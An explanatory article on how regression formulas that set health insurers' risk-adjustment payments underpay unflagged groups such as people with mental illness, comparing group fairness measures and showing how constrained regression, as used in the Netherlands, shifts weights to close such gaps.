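# Group fairness constraints and penalties in regression models that predict health care spending

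## What do spending-prediction models do, and how do they fail some groups?

Risk adjustment, usually called risk equalization in Europe, means setting payments to health insurers by the predicted spending of the people they enrol. Governments use it where private insurers compete for members but are not allowed to charge sick people more. The predictions come from a regression model that statisticians fit to the past diagnoses and medical bills of a large population. The resulting formula assigns an amount of money to each characteristic it includes, such as an age band or a diagnosis. These characteristics are called risk adjusters.

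Van de Ven, Hamstra and colleagues (2022), in *The goal of risk equalization in regulated competitive health insurance markets*, trace the need for a risk-adjustment formula to the rules of these markets. In an unregulated market, an insurer matches each premium to the costs it expects from that customer. It charges high-risk people more, designs cheap products for healthy people, or turns applicants away. Regulators who want affordable cover for everyone forbid this by requiring a single premium for all buyers of a product, a standard package of benefits, and acceptance of every applicant. Insurers can then expect to lose money on people with chronic illnesses and make money on healthy young people. Risk adjustment shifts money towards the insurers of sick people so that, in principle, every applicant is equally attractive to insurers.

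### Three formulas in use in 2026

In Medicare Advantage, private insurers cover people enrolled in Medicare, the US programme for older and disabled people. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, predicts each member's spending from age, sex, disability, eligibility for Medicaid (the programme for people on low incomes) and the diagnoses that doctors and hospitals recorded the year before. CMS's *Report to Congress* (2024) describes the formula in force in 2026, which sorts about 74,000 diagnosis codes into 266 condition groups, 115 of which affect payment.

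The formula mostly adds up dollar amounts for a person's characteristics and diagnoses. CMS gives the example of a 74-year-old man who is on Medicaid, lives at home, and has diabetes, heart failure and a heart attack on his record. His age and sex contribute $6,512, the diabetes $1,938, the heart failure $4,220 and the heart attack $5,128. Having both diabetes and heart failure adds another $1,905, because together they cost more than the sum of their separate costs. He also has a cough and a sprained wrist, which add nothing. The total of $19,703 is 1.894 times the average prediction, and CMS scales the insurer's payment for him by that score. The dollar amounts are based on 2018 diagnoses and 2019 spending. CMS proposed using newer data for 2027 but decided to keep the existing formula, according to its *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026).

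The US Marketplaces, which the Affordable Care Act created, sell insurance to individuals and families. Their formula has separate weights for each tier of plan because a Platinum plan pays a larger share of the same hospital bill than a Bronze one. In CMS's *2026 Benefit Year Final HHS Risk Adjustment Model Coefficients* (2025), a woman aged 40 to 44 in a mid-range Silver plan has a weight of 0.287, and a diagnosis of bipolar disorder or severe major depression adds 0.742. Some prescriptions also have weights, such as 1.022 for insulin. CMS uses the resulting scores to move money from insurers with healthier members to insurers with sicker ones.

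In the Netherlands everyone must buy basic cover from one of several competing insurers. Ministerie van VWS's *Regeling risicoverevening 2026* (2025), the Dutch health ministry's draft regulation, divides €65.8 billion of expected spending among the insurers, including €6.1 billion for mental health care. Insurers collect part of the total themselves, through a standard premium of €1,812 per paying adult and a compulsory deductible, and the government pays out the remaining €35.8 billion or so. Besides age, sex, diagnoses and medicines, the unusually long list of risk adjusters includes region, source of income, socioeconomic status and high costs in earlier years. Since 2024 the adjusters' weights have come from constrained regression, which is least squares with an added condition.

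### Least squares, and what it guarantees

Ordinary least squares (OLS) is the standard way to find the weights. Write Yₖ for what person k actually cost and Ŷₖ for the prediction, which is the sum of the person's risk adjusters Xₖₚ, each multiplied by its weight θₚ. Most adjusters equal 1 if the person has the characteristic and 0 otherwise. The difference Yₖ − Ŷₖ is the residual, and it is positive when a person costs more than the formula predicts. OLS picks the weights that make the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible:

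minimise Σₖ (Yₖ − Σₚ θₚXₖₚ)²

The usual summary of how well the result fits is R-squared, the share of the variation in individual spending that the model explains. With Ȳ for average spending,

R² = 1 − Σₖ (Yₖ − Ŷₖ)² / Σₖ (Yₖ − Ȳ)²

A formula that predicted the average for everybody would have an R-squared of 0, and a perfect one would have an R-squared of 1. CMS fits the Medicare Advantage formula separately to several groups, such as disabled people without Medicaid. Across the groups living at home, R-squared ranges from 0.116 to 0.189. For adults in the Marketplaces, it ranges from 0.39 to 0.44, partly because that formula includes drugs and uses diagnoses from the same year as the spending. Values this low are unsurprising, because much of next year's spending depends on accidents and sudden illness, which nobody can forecast. An insurer with many members can expect these unpredictable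 costs to average out.

Errors that do not average out are another matter, and here OLS has a useful property. At the minimum, a tiny change in any weight leaves the sum of squares unchanged. Setting the derivative with respect to each θₚ to zero therefore gives one equation for every risk adjuster:

Σₖ Xₖₚ (Yₖ − Ŷₖ) = 0

If adjuster p marks membership of a group, such as people with schizophrenia, then Xₖₚ is 1 for them and 0 for everyone else. Only their residuals remain in the sum, so those residuals add up to zero. The formula may be badly wrong about any one of them, but their total predicted spending equals their total actual spending. If the totals differed, OLS could reduce the squared error further by changing the schizophrenia weight.

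This holds exactly only in the data used to fit the model, and only for weights estimated without constraints. CMS sometimes forces related diagnoses to share a weight, and the formula can then underpredict spending for the more severe ones. Diabetes with severe acute complications has the same weight as milder diabetes, and the formula predicts only 85% of actual spending for patients with those complications. The figure is 86% for acute-on-chronic heart failure, which shares its weight with less severe forms. For most other conditions with a risk adjuster, predicted and actual spending are nearly equal.

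### Groups without a risk adjuster

An unflagged group, meaning one without its own risk adjuster, also has no equation of its own, so OLS does not force its average error to be zero.

The formula's average shortfall per member is γ(1 − a). Here γ is the weight the group's flag would receive if it were added to the formula, which is the extra cost of membership given all the other adjusters. The prediction already includes some of that cost because members tend, for example, to be older or to have other diagnoses that the formula counts. The value a measures how well the existing adjusters predict membership, and is the average prediction among members when the missing flag is regressed on those adjusters. The shortfall is zero only if membership adds no cost or the other adjusters identify the members perfectly.

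Zink and Rose (2020), in *Fair regression for health care spending*, use a simple case in which people with mental health and substance use disorders cost $10,000 each and the formula predicts $8,000. One way to arrive at those figures is for the formula to omit a flag worth $2,500 while other adjusters capture a fifth of that amount, leaving 0.8 × $2,500 = $2,000 unpaid. Residuals sum to zero within each age and sex band, and everybody belongs to a band, so they also sum to zero across the whole population. If the underpaid group makes up a fifth of the population, the formula therefore overpays for everyone else by an average of $500 per person.

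More data does not correct the shortfall. A larger sample only gives more precise estimates of the same weights. Refitting the formula on new records each year still leaves the group underpaid for as long as the flag is missing and the group continues to cost more.

Both US formulas include weights for schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and several other psychiatric diagnoses, but these flags cover only some people with mental illness. In a sample of 100,000 privately insured American adults, Zink and Rose found that 13.8% had a recorded diagnosis of a mental health or substance use disorder. Only 2.6% of the sample fell into the payment formula's condition groups for these disorders, so roughly four in five people with a diagnosis had no psychiatric flag.

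Such omissions are often deliberate. CMS leaves out diagnoses that are vague or that doctors record inconsistently, because an insurer could raise the payments it receives by having more of them recorded. As a result, according to CMS's own figures, the formula underpredicts spending for most of the condition groups it leaves out, though usually by less than 15%.

A model can include a risk adjuster for a group and still mispredict spending for some people within it. Medicare Advantage has a risk adjuster for HIV, yet predicted spending is 18.5% too high for HIV patients with one to three chronic conditions and 11.4% too low for those with ten or more. An insurer that can tell these patients apart still has a reason to prefer those with fewer conditions.

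R-squared is a poor guide to how well a formula predicts a group's average spending, because it pools everyone's errors into one number. Before 2000, Medicare paid private plans using a formula based on little more than age, sex and a few facts about a person's circumstances. It explained less than 1% of the variation in individual spending, but its average predictions for age and sex groups could be almost exactly right because it had variables for those groups. A modern formula explains far more of the variation, but its average prediction can still be off by thousands of dollars for a group it has no variable for.

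The Dutch experience suggests that a long list of adjusters shrinks the problem without removing it. The Dutch formula began in 1993 with only age and sex, and adjusters have been added over the three decades since. In *WPR-analyse risicoverevening 2026*, van Kleef, van Vliet and Vanhommerig (2026) checked the 2026 formula against information it does not use, including diagnoses from general practitioners' records and people's answers to health surveys. They found that the system compensates for most of the predictable cost differences between groups but still falls short for some, including groups defined by mental health.

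### What insurers do about it

An insurer that enrols 1,000 people from the $10,000 group loses $2 million a year on them, however well it manages their care. It must accept them if they apply, but it has considerable influence over whether they want to apply.

Van de Ven and colleagues point out that an insurer does not need to know which applicants are costly, only that it is underpaid for patients with a certain disease and that those patients care about the quality of a certain treatment. It can then skimp on that treatment or decline to contract with the clinics that have the best reputation for it. CMS gives a more direct example, in which high copayments for specialist visits deter people who need specialists. Van de Ven and colleagues worry most about what happens if every insurer does the same. No insurer then ends up with healthier members than its rivals, so the problem does not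 show up in enrolment figures, but care for these patients gets worse everywhere and doctors learn that a reputation for treating them well hurts their business.

The argument so far rests on incentives. As evidence that insurers act on them, Zink and Rose cite Shepard's study of hospital networks on the Massachusetts insurance exchange, Carey's study of the drug benefits of Medicare plans, and Geruso, Layton and Prinz's study of the drug lists of Marketplace plans. They conclude that insurers do adjust the drugs, services and providers they cover to make their plans less attractive to underpaid groups. These studies are relevant because they look at plan design, which is the part insurers control.

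Enrolment patterns are weaker evidence because they reflect both what insurers do and what customers choose. Under Medicare's old demographic formula, private plans attracted healthier people than average, and research at the time found that this raised Medicare's total spending. In the Netherlands, van Kleef and colleagues report that healthy groups more often choose the highest voluntary deductible or a policy with restrictive conditions. After risk adjustment, insurers had an average surplus on people who switched to a cheaper policy for 2023 and an average deficit on those who switched to a more expensive one. This could be because restricted policies attract people for whom the formula pays too much, or because cheaper policies deliver care more efficiently. I would not be surprised if both were true, and van Kleef and colleagues caution against attributing the whole difference to risk.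 Even where risk does differ, healthy people may well have chosen restricted policies without any insurer trying to attract them.

Zink and Rose treat a group's average error as a question of fairness because payments based on the predictions affect how insurers design their plans. They call a formula unfair if it underpredicts spending for a group chosen in advance and so gives insurers a reason to treat that group differently. Patients in that group may then find that their plan covers fewer drugs or leaves out a clinic. People with mental illness cost more on average, so a formula that predicted the same spending for them as for everyone else would underpay their insurers by even more than present formulas do. This makes the problem different from many others in the study of fair algorithms, where the aim is similar predictions for different groups.

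## How can fairness to a group be measured when the outcome is money?

Building fairness into a regression requires a numerical measure of unfairness. Researchers use several, which can be illustrated with an example of ten people. Two of the ten have a mental illness. One of these two costs $2,000 in a year and the other $18,000, an average of $10,000. Of the other eight, four cost $4,000 each and four cost $6,000 each, an average of $5,000. The regression formula has no information that distinguishes people within either group, so it predicts $8,000 for each person with a mental illness and $5,500 for each of the others. Predicted and actual spending both total $60,000, as they would after an OLS fit.

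### Four measures of a group's average error

Net compensation is a group's average predicted spending minus its average actual spending. For a group with n members,

NC = (1/n) Σᵢ (Ŷᵢ − Yᵢ)

This comes to −$2,000 for the people with a mental illness, which means undercompensation, and +$500 for everyone else. The predictive ratio expresses the same error as a proportion:

PR = Σᵢ Ŷᵢ / Σᵢ Yᵢ

The ratio is 0.8 for the group and 1.1 for the others.

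Both measures come from research on health insurance. Zink and Rose added two from the study of fair algorithms. The mean residual difference, which they took from Calders, Karim and colleagues (2013), is the group's net compensation minus that of everyone else, written here as NC′:

MRD = NC − NC′

In the example it is −$2,000 − $500 = −$2,500. Their other addition is the covariance between membership and the residual. Let A equal 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, and let p be the group's share of the population. Expanding the covariance gives

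Cov(A, Y − Ŷ) = −p(1 − p) × MRD

which is 0.2 × 0.8 × 2,500 = 400. The sign flips because the residual is actual minus predicted spending, so a positive covariance means that members tend to cost more than the formula predicts.

When total payments equal total spending, the four measures carry nearly the same information. The group's shortfall must then equal everyone else's surplus, so p × NC + (1 − p) × NC′ = 0, and it follows that

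NC′ = −NC × p/(1 − p)

MRD = NC/(1 − p)

Cov = −p × NC

PR = 1 + NC/(the group's average spending)

If any one of these measures shows no average error, the others do too. The relations hold closely in real data. In Zink and Rose's sample, people with a mental health or substance use disorder made up 13.8% of the total, and OLS underpredicted their spending by $1,872 on average. The formulas above imply an average overprediction of $300 for everyone else, a mean residual difference of −$2,172 and a covariance of 258. Zink and Rose report $293, −$2,165 and 256. The differences come from rounding and from their use of people left out of the fit, whose total predicted and actual spending need not match exactly.

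The measures can still rank groups differently. Covariance depends heavily on a group's size because it spreads the group's total shortfall over the whole population. In the example, the two people are short by $4,000 in total, or $400 for each of the ten people in the population. A group with the same $2,000 shortfall per member but only 1% of the population would have a covariance of $20. An agency that ranked groups by covariance would put this group near the bottom, even though an insurer loses just as much on each member. The predictive ratio can also mislead, because a $2,000 shortfall per member gives a ratio of 0.8 in a group that costs $10,000 per person and 0.95 in a group that costs $40,000.

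The measures also differ when total payments do not match total spending. If the government cut every payment in the example by $500, net compensation would fall to −$2,500 for the group and to zero for the others. The mean residual difference and the covariance would not change, because they reflect only the gap between the groups. That gap is arguably what matters for an insurer's choice between two kinds of customer, but it does not show whether payments are too low overall.

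### Why equal predictions are the wrong target

Much of the research on fair algorithms has a different aim, which is to make the predictions themselves alike across groups. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, define statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, as independence between the prediction and group membership. For every amount z and every group,

P(Ŷ ≥ z | group) = P(Ŷ ≥ z)

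In health insurance, this would require the formula to predict more than $5,000 for the same share of people with and without a mental illness, and the same for $20,000 or any other amount. A weaker version requires only that the average prediction be equal for the two groups. The simplest way to meet either requirement is to pay $6,000 for each of the ten people. The table compares that with the present formula and with one that pays the group's average cost for each person.

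| | Present formula | Same payment for everyone | Average cost of each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment per group member | $8,000 | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| Payment per other person | $5,500 | $6,000 | $5,000 |
| Net compensation, group | −$2,000 | −$4,000 | $0 |
| Net compensation, others | +$500 | +$1,000 | $0 |
| Predictive ratio, group | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Mean residual difference | −$2,500 | −$5,000 | $0 |
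| Covariance | 400 | 800 | 0 |

Paying the same amount for people in the group as for everyone else doubles both the group's shortfall and the surplus on everyone else. Zink and Rose therefore reject similar predictions across groups as a measure of fairness and instead use residuals, the differences between actual and predicted spending.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about premiums that depend on personal risk. If two groups differ in average risk, comparing their average premiums compares people with different risks. An insurer could also equalise the averages by charging one very-low-risk person almost nothing, which would not help the rest of that person's group. The same work notes that community rating, where everybody pays the same premium, does achieve parity. Markets with risk adjustment therefore already have a form of parity for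 customers. Because customers pay the same premium whatever their group, the payment to the insurer has to differ between groups.

Parity makes more sense in hiring than in risk adjustment, where payments have to cover the cost of care. Different groups may have an equal claim to jobs, and past hiring decisions may be a poor guide to who deserves them. Agarwal and colleagues link parity to affirmative action and to US guidelines under which each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's.

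### Small average errors and small individual errors

A payment of $10,000 for each person with a mental illness removes the group's average error, and yet it is $8,000 too high for one of them and $8,000 too low for the other. The average squared error in a group has two parts:

(1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − Ŷᵢ)² = NC² + variance of the errors

Under the present formula, the average squared error is 2,000² + 8,000², or 68 million. Paying $10,000 for each person reduces it only to 64 million. If a formula with better information paid $3,000 for the cheaper person and $15,000 for the more expensive one, the average squared error would drop to 5 million, but the group would still be $1,000 short on average. One formula can therefore have a smaller squared error for a group than another but a larger average shortfall. Similarly, Zink and Rose brought the average shortfall close to zero with formulas that explained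 only about 12% of the variation in individual spending.

An insurer has a reason to select patients based on errors in their predicted spending only when it can anticipate those errors, as it can for HIV patients with few or many other conditions. Squared error does not separate these predictable errors from those caused by unforeseeable accidents.

Some fairness objectives nevertheless target the size of individual errors. Agarwal and colleagues propose bounded group loss, which puts a ceiling ζ on the average loss in every group, where the loss ℓ might be the squared error:

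E[ℓ(Y, Ŷ) | group] ≤ ζ for every group

The regression uses the formula with the lowest overall loss among those that meet the ceiling. To find it, the algorithm fits a weighted regression, gives more weight to groups whose loss exceeds the ceiling, and fits again. Sometimes no formula can meet the ceiling. In the ten-person example, a formula cannot meet a ceiling of 60 million unless it distinguishes between the two people with a mental illness. Agarwal and colleagues take such a failure as a sign that the group needs more data or more informative variables. A ceiling of 70 million is too loose, because the present formula meets it while underpaying the group by $2,000 per person. Agarwal and colleagues tested only statistical parity in their experiments, so they offer no evidence on how bounded group loss performs in practice.

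Minimax group error does away with the choice of a ceiling. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, look for the model that makes the worst group's average loss as small as possible:

minimise over models: the largest value, across groups, of the group's average loss

Their algorithm also refits a regression many times, raising the weight on groups with large losses, and then makes each prediction with a model picked at random from those it fitted. A second version minimises overall error while keeping every group's loss under a ceiling, much like bounded group loss.

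Diana and colleagues make a good case against requiring equal errors in all groups, the obvious alternative to minimax. Once the worst group's error is as low as possible, the only way to equalise errors is to make predictions worse for other groups. They compared the two approaches on hourly bicycle rentals in Seoul, with the seasons as groups. Equalising raised the error for winter and autumn without lowering it for spring or summer. On data about reoffending in Florida, it raised every group's error rate to between 0.38 and 0.39, compared with a maximum of about 0.325 under minimax.

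Minimax has a weakness that matters for health spending, where costs vary far more among sick people than among healthy ones. Suppose the formula had no risk adjusters and had to pay one amount for all ten people. OLS would set it at $6,000. Minimax would set it at $10,000, because the squared error is larger for the people with a mental illness at any payment, and it is smallest when the payment equals their average cost. The government would then pay $100,000 for people who cost $60,000. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes the general problem that a group with very unpredictable outcomes can dominate the objective, whatever happens to the others.

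They propose to minimise the worst group's regret instead, which is its loss minus the lowest loss that any model of the same kind could achieve for that group alone. In the example, this subtracts 64 million for the people with a mental illness and 1 million for the others. The remainder is the squared distance between the payment and each group's average cost, and the larger of the two distances is smallest at a payment of $7,500. Regret is the better objective for spending data because it ignores variation that the formula cannot predict. Using it would still cost $75,000, however, so a regulator would have to require total payments to match total spending.

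With more than two groups, several models may tie for the lowest worst-group error but have very different errors for the other groups. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) breaks the tie by minimising the second-highest group error, then the third-highest, and so on.

### From early fair regression to current work

Calders and colleagues describe their 2013 paper as the first to study linear regression under constraints that control the effect of an attribute such as gender. They constrained either a model's average predictions or its average residuals, so their paper already offered a choice between parity and equal errors. They also separated out the part of a group difference that other, legitimate variables could explain. They tested their methods by predicting crime and correcting for differences between batches of data.

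Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, added a fairness penalty to the loss and varied its weight, λ, to trace how much accuracy each gain in fairness costs. The penalty compares pairs of people, i from one group and j from the other, and a weight d(yᵢ, yⱼ) counts a pair more heavily if their actual outcomes are close:

group penalty = [(1/n₁n₂) Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ)(Ŷᵢ − Ŷⱼ)]²

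individual penalty = (1/n₁n₂) Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ)(Ŷᵢ − Ŷⱼ)²

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. Suppose that in one pair of people with equal costs, the formula predicts $1,000 more for the person with a mental illness, and in another such pair it predicts $1,000 less. The two differences cancel in the group penalty but not in the individual penalty, which squares each difference before adding them, so both are positive.

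Weighting by outcome partly answers the objection to parity, because differences in predictions count for less when people's actual costs differ. But Berk and colleagues point out that all their penalties are zero for a model that makes the same prediction for everyone. As λ grows, the regression moves towards such a model. In the ten-person example, that means paying $6,000 for each person, which doubles the shortfall. Across six datasets, on subjects such as income, sentencing and credit default, they found that individual fairness usually reduced accuracy more than group fairness did. The size of the trade-off varied so much between datasets that they warn against general rules.

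Researchers have not yet settled on one measure. *FairMT* (2025), on models that perform several prediction tasks at once, states that group fairness in regression "lacks a universally adopted metric". Much recent theory still concerns demographic parity. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (2026) extends it to a range of loss functions, *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) imposes it only at chosen points of the distribution of predictions, and *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) allows limited departures from it. All three use a person's group as an input to the prediction, which would be awkward for a payment formula that deliberately omits a group's flag. By contrast, constraints on a group's average residual require membership data only when statisticians fit the formula.

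Research on fairness in health care has moved towards comparing prediction errors between groups. Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, argue that a focus on demographic parity limits the use of fair regression in health care, where the most pressing concern may be incompatible with it. They give each group its own penalty, which for continuous outcomes such as spending is the difference in mean residuals between that group and a chosen reference group. The choice of reference matters when there are several groups, because "everyone else" may include members of another underpaid group. Their simulations and kidney data involve yes-or-no outcomes, so the version for continuous outcomes still needs to be tested on spending.

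All the error-based measures depend on what insurers and doctors have recorded. Zink and Rose could count only people with a diagnosis code, so their figures leave out anyone whose mental illness no doctor had recorded. They also caution that their measures assume unbiased spending data. Suppose that the two people with a mental illness could not find a clinic to treat them, and that adequate care would have cost $12,000 each on average. A payment of $10,000 would give a net compensation of zero and a predictive ratio of 1, but an insurer that arranged adequate care would lose an average of $2,000 on each of them. For this reason, Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, use fair spending targets for minority racial and ethnic groups.

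## How does a constraint on a group's error change the formula?

Giving a group its own risk adjuster in an OLS regression brings the group's average error to zero, but regulators sometimes have a good reason not to add one. Dutch people who had used home care in the previous year cost their insurers an average of €8,696 each in 2012, and the formula built on those data paid an average of €1,231 too little per person. An adjuster for past home care would have closed this gap, but it would also have raised an insurer's payment the following year for every extra person who received home care. The health minister considered the adjuster unsuitable at the time for that reason.

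Van Kleef, McGuire and colleagues (2016), in *Improving risk equalization with constrained regression*, proposed leaving the adjuster out and adding a condition to the regression instead. The condition sends money to the group through the adjusters already in the formula. Home-care users are more likely than other people to have a serious hospital diagnosis, so higher payments for those diagnoses raise the average payment for home-care users. Some of the same researchers had suggested overpaying for such diagnoses before, but without a way to calculate how much to add to each weight. Constrained regression does that calculation. (A penalty, the other common approach, makes unfairness costly to the model without forbidding it.)

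Economists have long constrained regression weights, mostly to test hypotheses. An economist who suspects that earned and unearned income affect household spending equally can force their weights to be equal and see how much worse the model fits. In risk adjustment, Glazer and McGuire proposed constraints in 2002, with one for each service that an insurer might skimp on. Van Kleef and colleagues use a version that needs only one equation, and they suspect that nobody had tried Glazer and McGuire's on real data by then because its constraints were so complicated to specify.

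### One equation in the weights

The problem is to choose the weights that

minimise Σₖ (Yₖ − Ŷₖ)², subject to: average Ŷ in the group = T

where T is a target that the regulator chooses. Number the adjusters j, and let mⱼ be the share of the group's members who have characteristic j. Each person's payment is a sum of weights, so the group's average payment is the sum of the weights multiplied by those shares. The condition becomes

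Σⱼ θⱼmⱼ = T

The shares are known and only the weights are unknown, so the constraint is one linear equation, regardless of the group's size. Standard software can handle it. SAS (2020), whose statistical package van Kleef and colleagues used, explains that solving a regression with an equality constraint is mathematically similar to solving an ordinary one. Requiring a payment to be "at least" some amount needs a different procedure.

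To remove the whole shortfall, the regulator sets T to the group's average spending, C. To remove part of it, the regulator picks a share α of the gap to leave open:

T = C − α(C − P)

P is the group's average payment under OLS. For Dutch home-care users P was €7,465, so leaving 40% of the gap would mean a target of about €8,204. An α of 1 gives the OLS formula.

The equation uses only the group's average spending and average characteristics, so the regulator needs a good sample of the group but does not have to know who belongs to it in the whole population. Withagen-Koster, van Kleef and Eijkenaar (2020), in *Incorporating self-reported health measures in risk equalization through constrained regression*, used health survey answers from 379,054 Dutch adults to constrain a formula for 16.9 million people, because asking every resident about their health each year would cost too much. The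 respondents differed somewhat from the population, so the researchers reweighted them to match it on every risk adjuster, on deaths and on the distribution of spending. The reweighting matters because any error in the sample's average spending becomes an error in the target. If the sampled members cost €200 more on average than the group as a whole, a full correction would overpay for the group by about €200 per person.

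### A worked example

Suppose that a formula's only risk adjuster is for a condition that 200 of 1,000 people have. Another characteristic defines a group of 100 people, but the formula has no flag for it. In this group, the 60 people with the condition cost $10,000 each on average, and the 40 without it cost $4,000. Among the other 900 people, the 140 with the condition cost $7,000 on average, and the 760 without it cost $1,000. Belonging to the group therefore adds $3,000 to expected cost, with or without the condition. Adding a flag worth $3,000 to the formula would make the average error zero in all four cells.

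Without the flag, OLS sets each person's payment at the average cost of everyone with the condition, $7,900, or of everyone without it, $1,150. The group's average payment is 0.6 × 7,900 + 0.4 × 1,150 = $5,200. Its average cost is $7,600, so the group is underpaid by $2,400 per person.

Now require the formula to close the gap without changing the total of $2.5 million. Write b₁ for the payment with the condition and b₀ for the payment without it. The two requirements are

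0.6b₁ + 0.4b₀ = 7,600

0.2b₁ + 0.8b₀ = 2,500

The first equation sets the group's average payment, and the second sets the average for all 1,000 people. The solution is b₁ = $12,700 and b₀ = −$50. Replacing 7,600 with 6,400 closes only half of the gap and gives b₁ = $10,300 and b₀ = $550. The table shows the average error, payment minus cost, in each cell.

| | People | Average cost | OLS | Half the gap closed | Whole gap closed |
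|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group, with the condition | 60 | $10,000 | −$2,100 | +$300 | +$2,700 |
| Group, without it | 40 | $4,000 | −$2,850 | −$3,450 | −$4,050 |
| Others, with the condition | 140 | $7,000 | +$900 | +$3,300 | +$5,700 |
| Others, without it | 760 | $1,000 | +$150 | −$450 | −$1,050 |
| Whole group | 100 | $7,600 | −$2,400 | −$1,200 | $0 |
| Everyone else | 900 | $1,933 | +$267 | +$133 | $0 |

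The bottom two rows show what the regulator asked for, but the four cells above them look much worse. Because the formula can pay extra only for the condition, most of the extra money goes to insurers for the 140 people who have it but are not in the group, and those insurers were already overpaid. For the 40 group members without the condition, insurers are underpaid by more than before. Closing the whole gap moves $960,000 from payments for people without the condition to payments for people with it, but the group as a whole gains only $240,000.

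The payment of −$50 means that an insurer would have to pay $50 for each healthy person it enrolled. If a regulator ruled out negative payments, the most it could do would be to pay $12,500 for each person with the condition and nothing for each person without it, which would leave the group underpaid by $100.

The example is more restrictive than a real payment system because it has only two payments to set and two equations to satisfy, so only one formula is possible. The Dutch formula of 2015 had 138 variables, so very many sets of weights met the same two conditions, and least squares could be used to find the set that reduced accuracy the least.

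### The general solution and its cost

Let cₖ be the change in person k's payment compared with OLS. The new sum of squared errors is

Σₖ (Yₖ − Ŷₖ − cₖ)² = Σₖ (Yₖ − Ŷₖ)² − 2Σₖ cₖ(Yₖ − Ŷₖ) + Σₖ cₖ²

where Ŷₖ is still the OLS prediction. The middle term is zero. Each change is a sum of adjusters multiplied by changes in their weights, and OLS residuals sum to zero against every adjuster. This leaves a result that Pollock, in *Econometrics*, derives geometrically: any other set of weights adds exactly its squared distance from the OLS predictions. The problem is now to find the smallest changes, measured by Σₖ cₖ², that raise the group's average payment by an amount e and leave total payments alone.

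To find them, regress membership of the group on the existing adjusters, including an intercept. This gives each person a predicted chance of membership, âₖ. As before, let p be the group's share of the population and a the average of âₖ among members. Because the changes depend only on the adjusters, the two conditions combine into

Σₖ (âₖ − p)cₖ = Npe

Any part of the changes that is unrelated to âₖ − p adds to the squared error and contributes nothing to this sum. The best changes are therefore proportional to âₖ − p:

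cₖ = e(âₖ − p)/(a − p)

Payments rise for people whose recorded characteristics make membership more likely than average, and fall for everyone else. In the example, 60 of the 200 people with the condition belong to the group, so their predicted chance of membership is 0.30. For people without the condition, it is 40 in 800, or 0.05. With p = 0.10 and a = 0.20, the payment changes by 2e for people with the condition and by −0.5e for people without it. When e is $2,400, these changes are +$4,800 and −$1,200, as in the table.

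Squaring the changes and adding them up gives the cost in accuracy:

added squared error = Ne²/D², where D² = (a − p)/p

D² is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the group's average characteristics and the population's. This is a measure of distance that counts each difference relative to how much the characteristic varies, and avoids counting the same difference twice when two characteristics tend to occur together. Written with matrices,

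D² = dᵀS⁻¹d

where d lists the differences between the group's averages and the population's, and S is the covariance matrix of the adjusters. With a single adjuster, D² is the squared difference divided by the variance. In the example, 60% of the group have the condition against 20% of the population, so D² = 0.4²/0.16 = 1. Closing the whole gap adds 1,000 × 2,400² = 5.76 billion to the squared error, and closing half of it adds 1.44 billion.

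The same notation gives the new weights. Each one moves away from its OLS value in proportion to e:

θ = θ(OLS) + (e/D²)S⁻¹d

and the intercept shifts to keep total payments fixed. The working-paper version, *Improving Risk Equalization with Constrained Regression* by van Kleef, McGuire and colleagues (2015), states the solution for any number of linear constraints. If each column of a matrix Q holds the known numbers of one constraint, and t lists the targets, then

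θ = θ(OLS) − (XᵀX)⁻¹Q[Qᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹Q]⁻¹(Qᵀθ(OLS) − t)

The targets appear only once in the formula, multiplied by terms that depend only on the data. Moving a target twice as far therefore changes every weight, and every person's payment, by twice as much. Each group's average error changes linearly as the regulator tightens the constraint, and van Kleef and colleagues found the same pattern in Dutch data.

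The loss of accuracy grows with the square of e. R-squared falls by e² / (D² × the variance of individual spending). If spending in the example had a standard deviation of $12,000, OLS would have an R-squared of about 5.1%. Closing half the gap would reduce it to 4.1%, and closing all of it to 1.1%. For any gap, closing the first tenth causes 1% of the total loss in R-squared, and closing the last tenth causes 19%. This is the best argument for a partial constraint. Van Kleef and colleagues expect that a modest constraint can usually reduce an omitted group's shortfall meaningfully while creating only small errors for flagged groups, provided that the omitted group is correlated with some of the adjusters.

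### Groups that a constraint can barely help

For a given shortfall, closing the gap adds less squared error when D² is larger. D² is large when the existing adjusters identify the group's members well, and it reaches its maximum of (1 − p)/p when they identify them perfectly. If only 30% of the group in the example had the flagged condition, against the same 20% of the population, and the shortfall were still $2,400, D² would drop from 1 to 0.0625 and closing the gap would add 16 times as much squared error. The extra payment for having the condition would have to rise by $24,000 instead of $6,000.

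If exactly 20% of the group had the condition, no weights would work, because the group's average payment would equal the population's under every formula, and that average cannot rise when the total is fixed. With any number of adjusters, a constraint cannot help a group that matches the population's average on every adjuster, however expensive its members are.

*Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri, 2026) derives the same kind of formula for software that predicts how students learn. Its constraint makes the average predictions for two groups of students more alike, and here too, halving the gap loses a quarter as much accuracy as removing it. But the loss can never exceed that from replacing all the predictions with a single average, which would also remove the gap. If the data contain little information about which group a student belongs to, the average predictions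 barely differ between the groups, so there is little gap to remove. Underpayment, in contrast, depends on members' actual spending, so it remains even when the adjusters contain no information about membership, and the loss of accuracy from correcting it has no upper limit.

The work of Hounzinhin and colleagues also suggests a way to correct a group's error with less loss of overall fit. A group can look average on each adjuster separately but still stand out on combinations of them, for example if its members tend to be young people with a condition or old people without it. A formula that includes a term for having the condition at a young age can then direct money to the group, which a purely additive formula cannot do. In a small artificial example, they show that a correction that ignores such a combination reduces overall fit twice as much as one that uses it.

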